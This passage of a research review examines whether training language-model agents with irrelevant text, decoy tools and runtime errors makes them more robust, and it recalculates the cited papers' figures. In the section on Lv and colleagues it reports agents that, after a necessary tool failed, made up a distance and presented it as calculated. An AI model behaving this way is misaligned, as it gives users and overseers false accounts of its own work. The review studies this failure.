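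Meituan created the noisy tests with its own automated system and describes the training and test noise in similar terms. As with NoisyAgent, the comparison therefore mainly measures resistance to noise like that seen in training. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which presumably had not trained on Meituan's noise, resisted it better than LongCat did. GPT-5.2 scored 24.3% on clean VitaBench and 19.0% on the noisy version, keeping 78% of its score, while LongCat kept 70%.

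## Does training with irrelevant text help on tasks outside the training set?

NoisyAgent's results do not settle whether training with irrelevant text on one task helps on another. In the simplest experiments on this question, the model reads one text and answers a single problem without calling tools.

### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school mathematics problems that models of the time could solve. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

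With a worked example in its prompt, an OpenAI model solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. Each problem had many altered versions, and the model solved every version it was given for only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was lower when the added sentences were on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when they were on another topic (80.7%).

Some errors came directly from the added sentence. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the added sentence is that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. When asked what Maria spends on soap in a year, the model applied the neighbour's 10 months to Maria and answered $960 instead of $48.

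Shi and colleagues did not train the model, but adding an irrelevant sentence to the worked example in the prompt raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%. The sentence mentioned someone's peaches in a problem about apples. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8% without demonstrating any distractor, so the demonstration may have helped mainly by indicating that some of the text might not matter.

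Average accuracy is now much more stable in the best models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (*The Illusion of Robustness*, 2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark. But accuracy fell on some questions and rose on others. On the 10% of questions where GPT-5.5 lost the most, its accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark, after a correction for chance. For Mistral Large 3, the drop was as large as 53 points.

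Irrelevant text can also affect a model that recognizes it as irrelevant. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% less reasoning than usual, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The researchers read the reasoning of a related model and found that it briefly dismissed such passages but was less likely to check its answers.

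Different distractors may do harm through some of the same parts of a model. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Blocking about ten of them from reading the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

### Training with few or many distractors

To study training directly, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a problem generator called GSM-DC. It works in three steps:

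1. Draw a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow means that one quantity is needed to calculate another. Choose a path of calculations that leads to the answer.
2. Add other quantities. These may depend on quantities in the path, but the path never depends on them, so the answer can't change.
3. Turn the graph into sentences and shuffle them.

In one problem, the Arts Campus has three T&T supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that. The question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The easiest version adds one sentence about shops on another campus, while the hardest adds at least a dozen.

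The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. They repeated the training with different numbers of distractors, then tested each model on problems of up to 22 steps. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16 to 22 steps, clean | 16 to 22 steps, distractors |
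|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

Training with many distractors cut the robustness gap within the trained range from 46 points to about 4 without lowering clean accuracy. On longer problems, it raised accuracy by 5.4 points with distractors and by about half as much, 2.8 points, without them.

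The longer problems are also a weak test of distraction. GSM-DC limits the size of each graph, so a long solution leaves less room for distractors. This may be why even the model trained without distractors had a gap of only 4 points on them.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety, because training with many distractors worked better than training with a mixture. Training with many was also the best preparation for problems with only a few. This result differs from that of the image classifiers, which did best at the level of corruption they had trained on.

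However, the models trained with a few or a moderate number of distractors did worse on long problems than the model trained with none. They also lost 13 to 15 points on short, clean problems. Training with many distractors did not damage ordinary problem-solving, and it is hard to see why training with fewer would, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

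Searching over candidate steps helped about as much on the longer problems. A second model scored several candidate steps and the search continued from the best ones, which raised the accuracy of the model trained with many distractors from 18.6% to 24.2%.

These longer problems are new tasks only in a narrow sense, because they use the same vocabulary, sentence templates and distractors as the training problems.

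### From one subject to another

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks. They trained models on general questions, then tested them on 11 datasets covering document search, reasoning, social bias, customer service with tools and other tasks. The distractors in both training and testing were random documents, unrelated chat histories, or text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

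The researchers compared supervised training with two kinds of reinforcement learning: one rewarded only the final answer, and the other also rewarded the model for picking out a useful hint from the surrounding text. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Supervised | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
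| Reward for the answer | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reward for the answer and the hint | 44.6 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

These are harmonic means, which give low scores more influence than ordinary averages do. The paper reports 55.5 for the last method with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in its table is 44.6.

Supervised training made the model much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to forgetting. Rodionov and colleagues also found that supervised training did little to protect models from irrelevant text. Rewarding the model for finding the hint probably helped because, when only the answer is rewarded, a model that already knew or guessed the answer gets the same reward as one that used the right passage.

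The improvement carried over to new datasets, but its cause is uncertain. The trained model was compared with the model before training, not with one trained on the same questions without distractors, so general practice at answering questions could account for part of the improvement. The benefit was much smaller for a 30-billion-parameter model, whose score with random documents rose from 45.5 to 47.6 under the best method.

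Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained models only on mathematics and tested them on other subjects too. A single model both solves the problems and writes misleading hints to make itself fail. For each problem, it makes eight attempts without a hint, writes two hints, and makes eight more attempts with each. The reward for writing a hint is

$$R_{\text{hint}}=\hat p(q)-\hat p(q,h)$$

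where $\hat p(q)$ is the success rate on problem $q$ alone and $\hat p(q,h)$ is the success rate with hint $h$. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts without a hint and two of eight with one, the hint earns 0.5. A hint for a problem that the model can never solve earns nothing, so the model has a reason to mislead itself on problems it can solve. The attempts with hints are also training for the solver, which earns a reward for reaching the correct answer anyway.

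The researchers then tested a 4-billion-parameter model on distractors from other sources. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the paper's measure of lost accuracy fell from 9.4 before training to 4.9 after. On elementary science questions, it fell from 19.0 to 16.2. On school mathematics problems containing irrelevant sentences, it stayed at about 3.

Practice with misleading mathematics therefore seems to have helped with other subjects, and with distractors that the model did not write itself. The test did not include a model trained the same way without the hints. However, three models trained on mathematics with helpful hints or guidance were, on average, no more resistant to distractors than the original model, which makes it less likely that extra mathematics practice alone explains the result.

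### Moving agents to a different environment

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for agents. They trained agents in one text environment and tested them in others. Besides the WebShop store and the ALFWorld household, they used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. All the agents started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting models. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. The second had supervised training on recordings from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. Each starting model then had 150 steps of reinforcement learning in a single environment, with or without added irrelevant text.

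In ALFWorld, the added text described extra objects, using template sentences like "Near the sink, there is a mug 3 that is covered in dust." In Sokoban, it described things outside the grid, such as "(8, 2) shows a Broken crate (beyond the wall; unreachable)."

Some of the sentences added in ALFWorld may have been misleading. For example, the program could add mentions of knives, and one task in the paper is to find two knives and put them in a drawer. An agent could waste steps looking for a knife that was mentioned but was not in the household.

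The paper's main text describes adding distractors to half of the rollouts, but its appendix lists this share only for the second starting model and gives 100% for the first. Even so, the first model's success in each training environment improved by at least as much with the added text as without it. By contrast, noise in every rollout had badly hurt NoisyAgent, perhaps because that noise included faults and false information as well as clutter.

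The table shows the first model's success rates, in per cent, in environments other than the one used for the final training.

| Trained in | Tested in | Before | After ordinary training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 12.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.5 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
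| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.0 | 24.8 |

Ordinary training in ALFWorld lowered the agent's performance in WebShop by 19.2 points, while training with added text lowered it by 10.6 points. The added text therefore prevented almost half of the loss. In the same run, the added text lowered success in Sokoban from 14.0% to 11.2%.

The second model lost less to begin with.

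| Trained in | Tested in | Before | After ordinary training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 38.3 | 30.5 | 30.3 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 14.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| ALFWorld | SciWorld | 18.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 14.1 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| WebShop | SciWorld | 18.0 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 20.0 | 20.8 |
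| Sokoban | WebShop | 38.3 | 34.0 | 37.0 |
| Sokoban | SciWorld | 18.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

Across both tables, added text improved 11 of the 15 results, worsened three and left one unchanged. Ordinary training lowered success in the other environments by an average of 6.8 points, and training with added text lowered it by 4.0. An agent trained with added text did better than it had before training in only one case. The second model's success in ALFWorld rose from 21.9% to 25.8% after it trained in WebShop.

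Liu and colleagues summarize each training run by adding up the success rates in the other environments and calculating the percentage change in the total. For the first model trained in ALFWorld, the total rises from 29.2 to 35.0, an increase of about 20%. The paper lists this increase as 32.6% in its table and as 7.0%, the second model's figure, in its text. For the first model's WebShop and Sokoban runs, the table lists 35.5% and 42.5%, but the increases calculated from the success rates are about 22% and 30%. The changes listed for the second model are correct.

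### Keeping old skills or gaining new ones?

The starting models had already been trained in some of the test environments. The first model had just been trained on WebShop, where added text produced its two largest improvements. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from forgetting less of this earlier training.

Sokoban is the only environment in which neither starting model had practised. Added text changed the Sokoban results by −2.8 and −1.8 points for the first model and by +1.2 and +2.8 for the second, which average close to zero. The differences are small, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between the three runs of each experiment. The study is therefore better evidence that added text protects existing skills than that it helps with unfamiliar tasks.

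Other training choices sometimes mattered more than adding irrelevant text. After training in Sokoban, the first model's success in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without added text and to 24.8% with it. The second model's supervised training had included recordings from WebShop, and its success there fell only from 38.3% to 34.0% without added text. Step-by-step reasoning had a still larger effect in one case. After training in ALFWorld, the second model succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time if it had written out its reasoning during training, but only 1.0% of the time if it had not.

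### Was it the amount of text?

Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text because they suspected that training does less damage to other skills when each observation contains more information. ALFWorld has the shortest observations, averaging about 1,600 characters, compared with about 2,900 to 3,100 in the other three environments. Agents trained in ALFWorld kept the least of their ability elsewhere.

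Four environments are too few to establish this, and character counts are a rough measure of information. A sample Sokoban observation lists 26 objects in about 400 characters, so the average of 3,114 characters probably includes the game's rules, which are the same at every step.

The researchers take the improvement from added text as causal evidence for their explanation. But the improvement doesn't grow with the amount of text. For the first model, the settings in the appendix work out to 25 extra sentences per observation in ALFWorld, but one product note and one advertisement on each WebShop product page. The recalculated improvements are nearly the same, at 20% in ALFWorld and 22% in WebShop. For the second model, 16 sentences in ALFWorld brought a 7% improvement, while two lines on a WebShop product page brought 33%.

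The variation in the added text may matter more than the amount. If small random changes keep an agent from relying on the exact form of a page, even one or two lines might be enough. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of variation from the effect of length, because the added text made observations both longer and more varied. Adding the same paragraph to every observation would have increased the length without adding variation.

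Training with added text usually improved the agents' success in the training environment about as much as ordinary training did, so they did not forget less simply because they had learned less. The largest shortfall was 4 points, for the second model in ALFWorld.

These tests changed the task and the environment but did not add unfamiliar kinds of distractors, such as decoy tools or pop-up windows, so they do not measure resistance to new distractions. An agent trained with irrelevant text might keep more of its shopping skill and still click on a misleading banner.

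## Does resistance extend to distractor families left out of training?

Chen and colleagues' tests of NoisyAgent did not include a distractor family that was clearly left out of training. Two other studies give more direct evidence on whether resistance to distraction generalizes. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on altered requests and tool lists, then tested it on runtime errors. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on three kinds of perturbation, separately and together, and tested each version on several kinds of problem.

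Zhou and colleagues call their test collection AgentRobustBench and their training method ToolRL-DR, where DR stands for domain randomization. An earlier version of the paper, *When Simulation Lies*, has the same main results but calls the test collection RobustBench-TC.

### Twenty-two perturbations in four groups

AgentRobustBench starts with 199 tasks from five existing collections. In each task, the agent reads a request and a short list of tools, and must call the right tool with the right arguments. If the request is "What is the capital of Brazil?", the correct call is `country_info.capital` with "Brazil" as the country. A program compares the agent's call with the stored answer.

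The researchers perturb these tasks in 22 ways. They found a matching bug report from a real software project for 18 of them. In one report, an agent program hung because two servers offered tools with the same name. The evidence for the other four is looser.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text ("observation") | 4 | The request reads "Find teh type of gene mutaiton" |
| Decoy tools ("action") | 6 | The list has two tools called `AddAgenda`, one without a description |
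| Misleading tool metadata ("reward") | 6 | The user wants a cheap option, and a more expensive tool has "Budget" in its name |
| Runtime errors ("transition") | 6 | The first tool call returns only a message that it timed out |

The quoted names are the researchers' own and refer to parts of the formal description of an agent's environment. "Reward" is a confusing name for the third group, because these perturbations change the advertised cost or speed of the tools, not the reward in training.

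In the runtime tests, the agent makes its first call, receives an error message and gets one more turn. It earns full credit if it then calls the correct tool, and none if it gives up. In one example, a user asked for a bank balance and supplied the token that the tool needed. After a timeout, a model trained on undisturbed tasks asked for the token again instead of calling the tool again.

Retrying makes sense after a timeout, but less so after an invalid-credentials error, because an identical call would normally fail again. The runtime tests give credit for retrying in both cases, so they measure how readily an agent retries more than how well it judges whether retrying could work.

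### Training without runtime errors

ToolRL-DR modifies ToolRL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train language models to call tools. An answer gets up to 1 point for its format and up to 3 for choosing the right tool and arguments. The model is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters.

Zhou and colleagues changed only the training data, replacing about 4,000 undisturbed examples with 3,905 perturbed ones spread evenly over the 16 types in the first three groups. The training and test tasks come from different collections.

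The training examples are fixed texts, but a runtime error appears only after the agent acts. Including runtime errors would have required software that responds to the agent during training. The researchers left these errors out and expected no improvement in how the agent handles them.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before any tool training, after ToolRL's training on clean examples, and after randomized training.

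| Test | Before | Clean training | Randomized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Altered text | 59.4 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Decoy tools | 41.3 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Misleading tool metadata | 16.2 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Runtime errors (held out) | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |

The robustness gap for runtime errors was 31.5 points after clean training and 23.1 after randomized training, which is about 27% smaller. Zhou and colleagues call this their most surprising finding and treat it as evidence that resistance transfers to failures the model never saw.

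However, the gap was only 23.7 points before any tool training, almost the same as after randomized training. Randomized training mostly avoided the widening that clean training caused.

The accuracies are slightly more favourable to transfer. On runtime errors, randomized training led to accuracy 8.9 points higher than clean training did. Clean training had lowered the original model's accuracy by 4.8 points, while randomized training raised it by 4.1. But randomized training also raised accuracy on undisturbed tasks by 3.5 points, so much of the 4.1-point gain could come from better tool use in general.

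Clean training similarly made other models less accurate after runtime errors. ToolRL raised the undisturbed accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57% to 70%, but lowered its accuracy after runtime errors from 37% to 33%. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, undisturbed accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, while accuracy after runtime errors fell by about one percentage point.

Supervised training on clean examples was far more harmful. It left the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 60% accuracy on undisturbed tasks but only about 2% after runtime errors. The model had presumably learned to imitate recordings in which nothing went wrong, so it had no examples of retrying after an error.

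### What changed after an error

The benefit differed between types of error, as these accuracies show.

| Error after the first call | Before | Clean training | Randomized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Too many requests | 19.1 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Invalid credentials | 19.6 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Server failure | 39.7 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Unreadable output | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
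| Output in the wrong format | 35.7 | 38.2 | 45.2 |

Randomized training only preserved the model's original accuracy on timeouts and excessive requests, but raised it by 5 to 10 points on the last three errors. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 7 points, and the researchers tested the statistical significance only of differences from the clean-trained model, not the original one.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to greater persistence, and their counts support this. Each model encountered runtime errors in 1,194 attempts. The clean-trained model gave up without a second call in about 380 of them, made a wrong call in 428 and succeeded in 386. The randomized model gave up in about 240, made a wrong call in about 462 and succeeded in 492. It tried again about 140 more times than the clean-trained model, and most of the extra attempts were correct.

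A model that has learned to produce a tool call despite strange names and typing errors may just be more willing to call a tool in any strange situation. Such persistence is useful, but it's different from being able to tell relevant information from irrelevant.

The benefit didn't require perturbing every training example. A second version, trained on equal parts clean and perturbed examples, reached 42.6% on runtime errors, slightly more than the fully randomized model, and 29.5% on misleading metadata, slightly less than that model.

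It is unknown how long the persistence lasts. In a further test, the same timeout could recur on up to three calls, and accuracy fell to 14.6%, from 47.7% with one error. The 47.7% is identical to the clean-trained model's score on timeouts, so the researchers seem to have tested that model, not the randomized one.

### A family that training didn't help with

Training on decoy tools did not make the model more resistant to them. The robustness gap was 14.3 points after clean training and 14.7 after randomized training, even though six of the 16 training types added decoys. Clean training alone raised accuracy on these tasks from 41.3% to 49.5%.

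Five of the six types give the decoy the same name as the correct tool. Zhou and colleagues suggest that telling such tools apart depends more on a model's capacity than on its training data. One 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better with decoys than without, which fits this explanation, but two others of the same size scored 10 and 12 points lower with them.

This failure affects how researchers interpret tests on held-out families. If a model trained only on altered text showed no improvement with decoy tools, its resistance may have failed to transfer, or it may have been unable to learn to resist decoy tools even with direct training. A useful experiment therefore needs three versions of the model: one trained without distractors, one trained on other families, and one also trained on the family being tested.

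### The equal-size test

Zhou and colleagues ran such an experiment for misleading tool metadata. They trained one model on altered text and decoy tools, and another on both of these plus misleading metadata. Each training set had 1,881 different perturbed examples, repeated to make 3,905. The settings and number of training steps were also the same, so the second model did not get more data.

The table shows the results in per cent. The undisturbed accuracies come from adding the reported gaps to the accuracies on misleading metadata.

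| Perturbations in training | Misleading metadata | Undisturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 63.8 |
| Altered text and decoy tools | 23.0 | 61.8 |
| Altered text, decoy tools and misleading metadata | 30.3 | 64.8 |

Training on the other two groups raised accuracy by 4.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.8. Adding the missing group raised it by another 7.3 points. If $A_0$ is the accuracy after clean training, $A_{\text{other}}$ the accuracy after training on other families, and $A_{\text{own}}$ the accuracy when training includes the family itself, then the share of the gain that transfers is

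$$\frac{A_{\text{other}}-A_0}{A_{\text{own}}-A_0}=\frac{23.0-18.8}{30.3-18.8}\approx 0.37$$

This share would be close to 1 if the agent had learned a general skill of ignoring distractions, and close to 0 if it had learned a separate filter for each distractor family. Here, a little over a third of the gain came without any training on misleading metadata.

The robustness gap gives a more favorable result. It fell from 45.0 points to 38.8 when training excluded metadata and to 34.5 when training included it, so almost 60% of the reduction seems to transfer. But part of that reduction comes from the second model's lower accuracy on undisturbed tasks, which leaves it with less to lose, so accuracy is the better measure here.

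No similar share can be calculated for runtime errors, because none of the models trained on them. The 27% reduction in that gap is measured against perfect resistance, and there is no way to tell how much of the achievable improvement it represents.

The equal-size test has several weaknesses. The clean-trained model is a public one that was trained on about 4,000 different examples, so only the other two models are a matched pair. The confidence interval reflects only the choice of test cases, not chance differences between training runs, and the paper reports only one run for each condition.

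Differences between random seeds can be large. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) compares two ways of arranging tool faults during reinforcement learning, with three seeds for each. One arrangement led by 4.0 points with the first seed, 1.0 with the second and 10.2 with the third. A transfer effect of 4.2 points from a single run could therefore be partly due to chance.

*Luck Is Not Skill* also keeps two types of fault out of training. The arrangements differed by an average of 2.3 points on these faults, but both agents had trained on other faults, so the difference doesn't measure how much fault training helps with unfamiliar ones.

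### How different was the held-out group?

Misleading metadata is a lot like decoy tools, since in both families the agent sees two similar tools and is rewarded for comparing them carefully. One decoy example adds a second tool called `AddAgenda` alongside the first, while one example of misleading metadata lists `AddAgenda` and `AddAgenda_1` and has the user ask for the cheaper one. For image classifiers, too, noise training helped most with the corruptions that resembled the training noise.

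Some of the metadata tasks are also questionable. Two of the six types add a tool with an abbreviated name and count only that tool as correct. In the example about Brazil, the agent must choose `cou_info.cap`, even though `country_info.capital` is still in the list and the request doesn't mention cost or speed. Even the fully randomized model, which was trained on these types, scored only 12% and 14% on them.

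Randomized training helped far more when the wrong tool had an attractive suffix such as "Budget". Accuracy on one of these types rose from 19.6% after clean training to 46.1% after fully randomized training. The equal-size test doesn't include results for each type, so it is unclear which types accounted for the 4.2-point gain that transferred.

The researchers also combined a typing error with misleading metadata and found no additional harm. But accuracy was only 6.9% with the misleading metadata alone, so it could hardly fall further. This is weak evidence that combinations are harmless, especially since combined changes reduced the performance of robot arms and pixel-based controllers more than single changes did.

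### Separate training for separate weaknesses

Lv and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in a simulated map service with 12 tools. The tools find places in Beijing, measure the distances between them and look up ticket prices. The researchers replaced the names and phone numbers with random ones, so the model had to use the tools instead of its memory. Each task takes one to six tool calls.

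With ordinary supervised training on 6,050 examples, accuracy on undisturbed tasks rose from 29% to 82%. The researchers then tested the model in four altered situations:

- **Changed description:** the ticket-price tool keeps its name, but its description now limits it to service fees. Another tool gives the ticket prices.
- **Redirection:** a tool returns an error that names a replacement.
- **Reversed order:** the information needed to use one tool now comes from a different tool, so the agent has to change the order of its calls. For instance, a tool that found a name from a phone number now finds a phone number from a name.
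- **Fatal error:** a necessary tool fails and there is no alternative, so the agent should decline to answer.

Ordinary training made the model worse at handling several of these changes. In one fatal-error task, the distance-measuring tool was unavailable, but the trained model still reported 10,343.2 metres as if it had calculated the distance.

To correct this, Lv and colleagues developed perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, which perturbs 30% of the training recordings. It has three components:

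- **Unexpected feedback** inserts a message that redirects the agent to another tool or reports that a value is out of date. The recording then shows the corrected call.
- **Unsolvable tasks** insert a fatal error with no alternative. The recording then ends with a refusal.
- **Renamed tools** have new names and reworded documentation.

The researchers trained models with all three components and with each alone. The first three results in the table are changes in accuracy from the undisturbed test, in percentage points. The last is the percentage of impossible tasks the model refused.

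| Training | Changed description | Redirection | Reversed order | Refusal after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| Clean recordings | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Unsolvable tasks only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Renamed tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

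Refusal behaves almost entirely like a separate filter. The model refused 99.2% of impossible tasks after training on such tasks, but only about 2% after training on either of the other components. The model trained on impossible tasks had not learned to refuse everything, since it was more accurate on the redirection test than the clean-trained model.

Training on unexpected feedback didn't teach refusal, even though both components insert messages in the same place. The agent should try another tool after unexpected feedback, but stop after a message that calls for refusal. Reading error messages more carefully is therefore not enough if the model has never practised the right response. AgentRobustBench gives credit for a second call after every error, so it would reward the agent for continuing after some similar messages when it should stop.

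The other tests show partial transfer. The next table gives the share of the gain that transfers, calculated as for the equal-size test. For Lv and colleagues, the gain from a test's own family is the improvement from the component they designed for it.

| Test | Training on another family | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading metadata (Zhou and colleagues) | Altered text and decoy tools | 37% |
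| Changed description (Lv and colleagues) | Unexpected feedback | 57% |
| Changed description | Unsolvable tasks | 32% |
| Redirection | Renamed tools | 26% |
| Redirection | Unsolvable tasks | 21% |
| Refusal after a fatal error | Renamed tools | 2% |
| Refusal after a fatal error | Unexpected feedback | 2% |

Some of this transfer may reflect less overfitting to the clean recordings rather than a skill learned from the perturbations. With clean training, the loss on changed descriptions was 67.7 points after 200 steps and 50.4 after 800, a larger difference than the 11.5 points gained from training on unsolvable tasks. The results for redirection are more convincing because the clean-trained model's loss stayed between 45 and 48 points throughout training.

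### Did the tests resemble the training?

Lv and colleagues write that they generated the training perturbations without knowing the test variations. The individual test examples may well have been new to the model, but two of the four tests use kinds of perturbation also used in training. The paper gives tool redirection as an example of the unexpected feedback in training, and it describes both the unsolvable training tasks and the fatal-error test as failures with no alternative tool. The near-perfect refusal rate and most of the gain on redirection therefore come from practice with the same kind of problem.

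The changed descriptions are only partly new, because training on renamed tools also included rewritten documentation. That rewriting was meant to preserve what each tool did, but in the test a tool keeps its familiar name while its function changes.

The reversed order is the best held-out example because no component included it. Training on renamed tools cut the loss from 28.0 points to 10.6, while the other two components made little difference or made it slightly worse. Lv and colleagues think the new names forced the model to read the descriptions instead of relying on familiar labels. An agent that reads the descriptions is more likely to notice that a tool needs different information.

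The size of this benefit is uncertain. A more detailed table in the appendix lists the clean-trained model's accuracy with the reversed order as 39.7%, which is 43 points below its undisturbed accuracy rather than 28. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The original model lost only 8.5 points with either the reversed order or redirection. As with AgentRobustBench, perturbed training may therefore help partly by avoiding damage that clean training causes. But the original model solved only 29% of undisturbed tasks, so it had much less accuracy to lose. Its refusal rate is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on solving tasks. Clean training lowered that rate from 12.2% to 0.2%, and training on unsolvable tasks raised it far above the original level.

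Longer training also reduced the benefit of perturbations. With all three components, the model scored 28.6 points above the baseline on changed descriptions after 200 steps but 4.1 points below it after 800. The baseline is probably the clean-trained model's score at the same stage, since a model is unlikely to do so much better with a misleading description than without one. That baseline rose from 66% to 82%, which accounts for only half of the 32.7-point change.

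### Resistance without perturbed training

Lv and colleagues applied their method only to supervised training. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning on undisturbed tasks, and it resisted several changes that were absent from its training. When a tool was unavailable and the error message named another, this model usually switched to the new tool. The model given supervised training on undisturbed tasks often continued with its original plan despite the message.

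The difference was also clear when the agents moved from maps to medical registration, where the tools and requests were new but the steps needed to solve a task stayed the same. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept 96% of its undisturbed accuracy, compared with 72% for the supervised model.

Even after reinforcement learning, the model kept only 48% of its accuracy when the order was reversed. After a fatal error, it often recognized that the tool had failed but invented an answer anyway. In one case, it wrote that the tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise". The researchers think rewarding only correct answers gives the model no reason to decline to answer.

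The training method can therefore provide some of the same resistance as perturbed examples. Lv and colleagues did not combine reinforcement learning with perturbed examples, so their study can't show how much the perturbations would add. Zhou and colleagues combined them, but their test of runtime errors mainly showed less damage from training.

### Who decides what counts as a new family?

Grouping perturbations differently could change how much transfer appears to occur. In the scheme of Xu and colleagues, for example, decoy tools and misleading metadata both affect tool descriptions as a source of information. Leaving misleading metadata out of training therefore still leaves in other perturbations of the same source. The scheme doesn't include runtime errors, because it covers only the input available to the agent during an interaction.

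Both training studies used distractor groups that the researchers chose themselves, without a measure of similarity like the one Mintun and colleagues used for image corruptions. A transfer share of 37% could therefore reflect a fairly general skill or a narrow one that happens to suit two related groups.

The experiments also cover few families. Zhou and colleagues held out runtime errors and misleading metadata, but not altered text or decoy tools. Lv and colleagues tested their three components alone and all together, but not in pairs. These results therefore show how far training on one kind of perturbation helps with another, but not whether training on many kinds helps with one that was left out.

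It is also unclear whether the results would hold for larger models. The two studies trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger models don't always have smaller gaps. In AgentRobustBench, one 32-billion-parameter model lost 40 points to runtime errors, while its 8-billion-parameter version lost 30. A larger model might learn more from the same perturbed examples, but neither training study tested this.

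Better experiments would need only modest compute. Each ToolRL-DR training run took a little over nine hours on two workstation graphics processors. At that rate, leaving out each of the 16 training types in turn would take about six days. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would take a few weeks and show whether a 4-point difference is more than chance.

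## Why does resistance transfer in some cases and not in others?

Training on altered text and decoy tools gave a small model about a third of the possible gain on misleading metadata, a family of distractions it had never trained on. In other cases, such training doesn't help with a new family, and it can make a model more vulnerable. A model with just three inputs can show how that happens.

### When one cue goes, another can take its place

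Let the correct label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model's inputs are a real signal $S$ and two spurious cues, $A$ and $B$. In training, each input equals $y$ plus its own random noise, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts $y$ as $w_S S+w_A A+w_B B$, using the least-squares weights, which minimize the average squared error.

At the minimum, the error has no correlation with any of the features. For $S$ this means

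$$\mathbb{E}\left[S\,(y-w_S S-w_A A-w_B B)\right]=1-2w_S-w_A-w_B=0$$

because $S^2$ averages 2 (1 from the label and 1 from the noise), while $Sy$, $SA$ and $SB$ each average 1. The conditions for $A$ and $B$ have the same form. All three weights are therefore equal, and $4w=1$ gives $w=1/4$.

Now suppose the trainer randomizes $A$ by replacing the label inside it with a coin flip. $A$ no longer correlates with $y$, $S$ or $B$, so its weight becomes 0. The condition for $S$ becomes $1-2w_S-w_B=0$, and the condition for $B$ is the same with the two weights swapped, so both weights rise to $1/3$.

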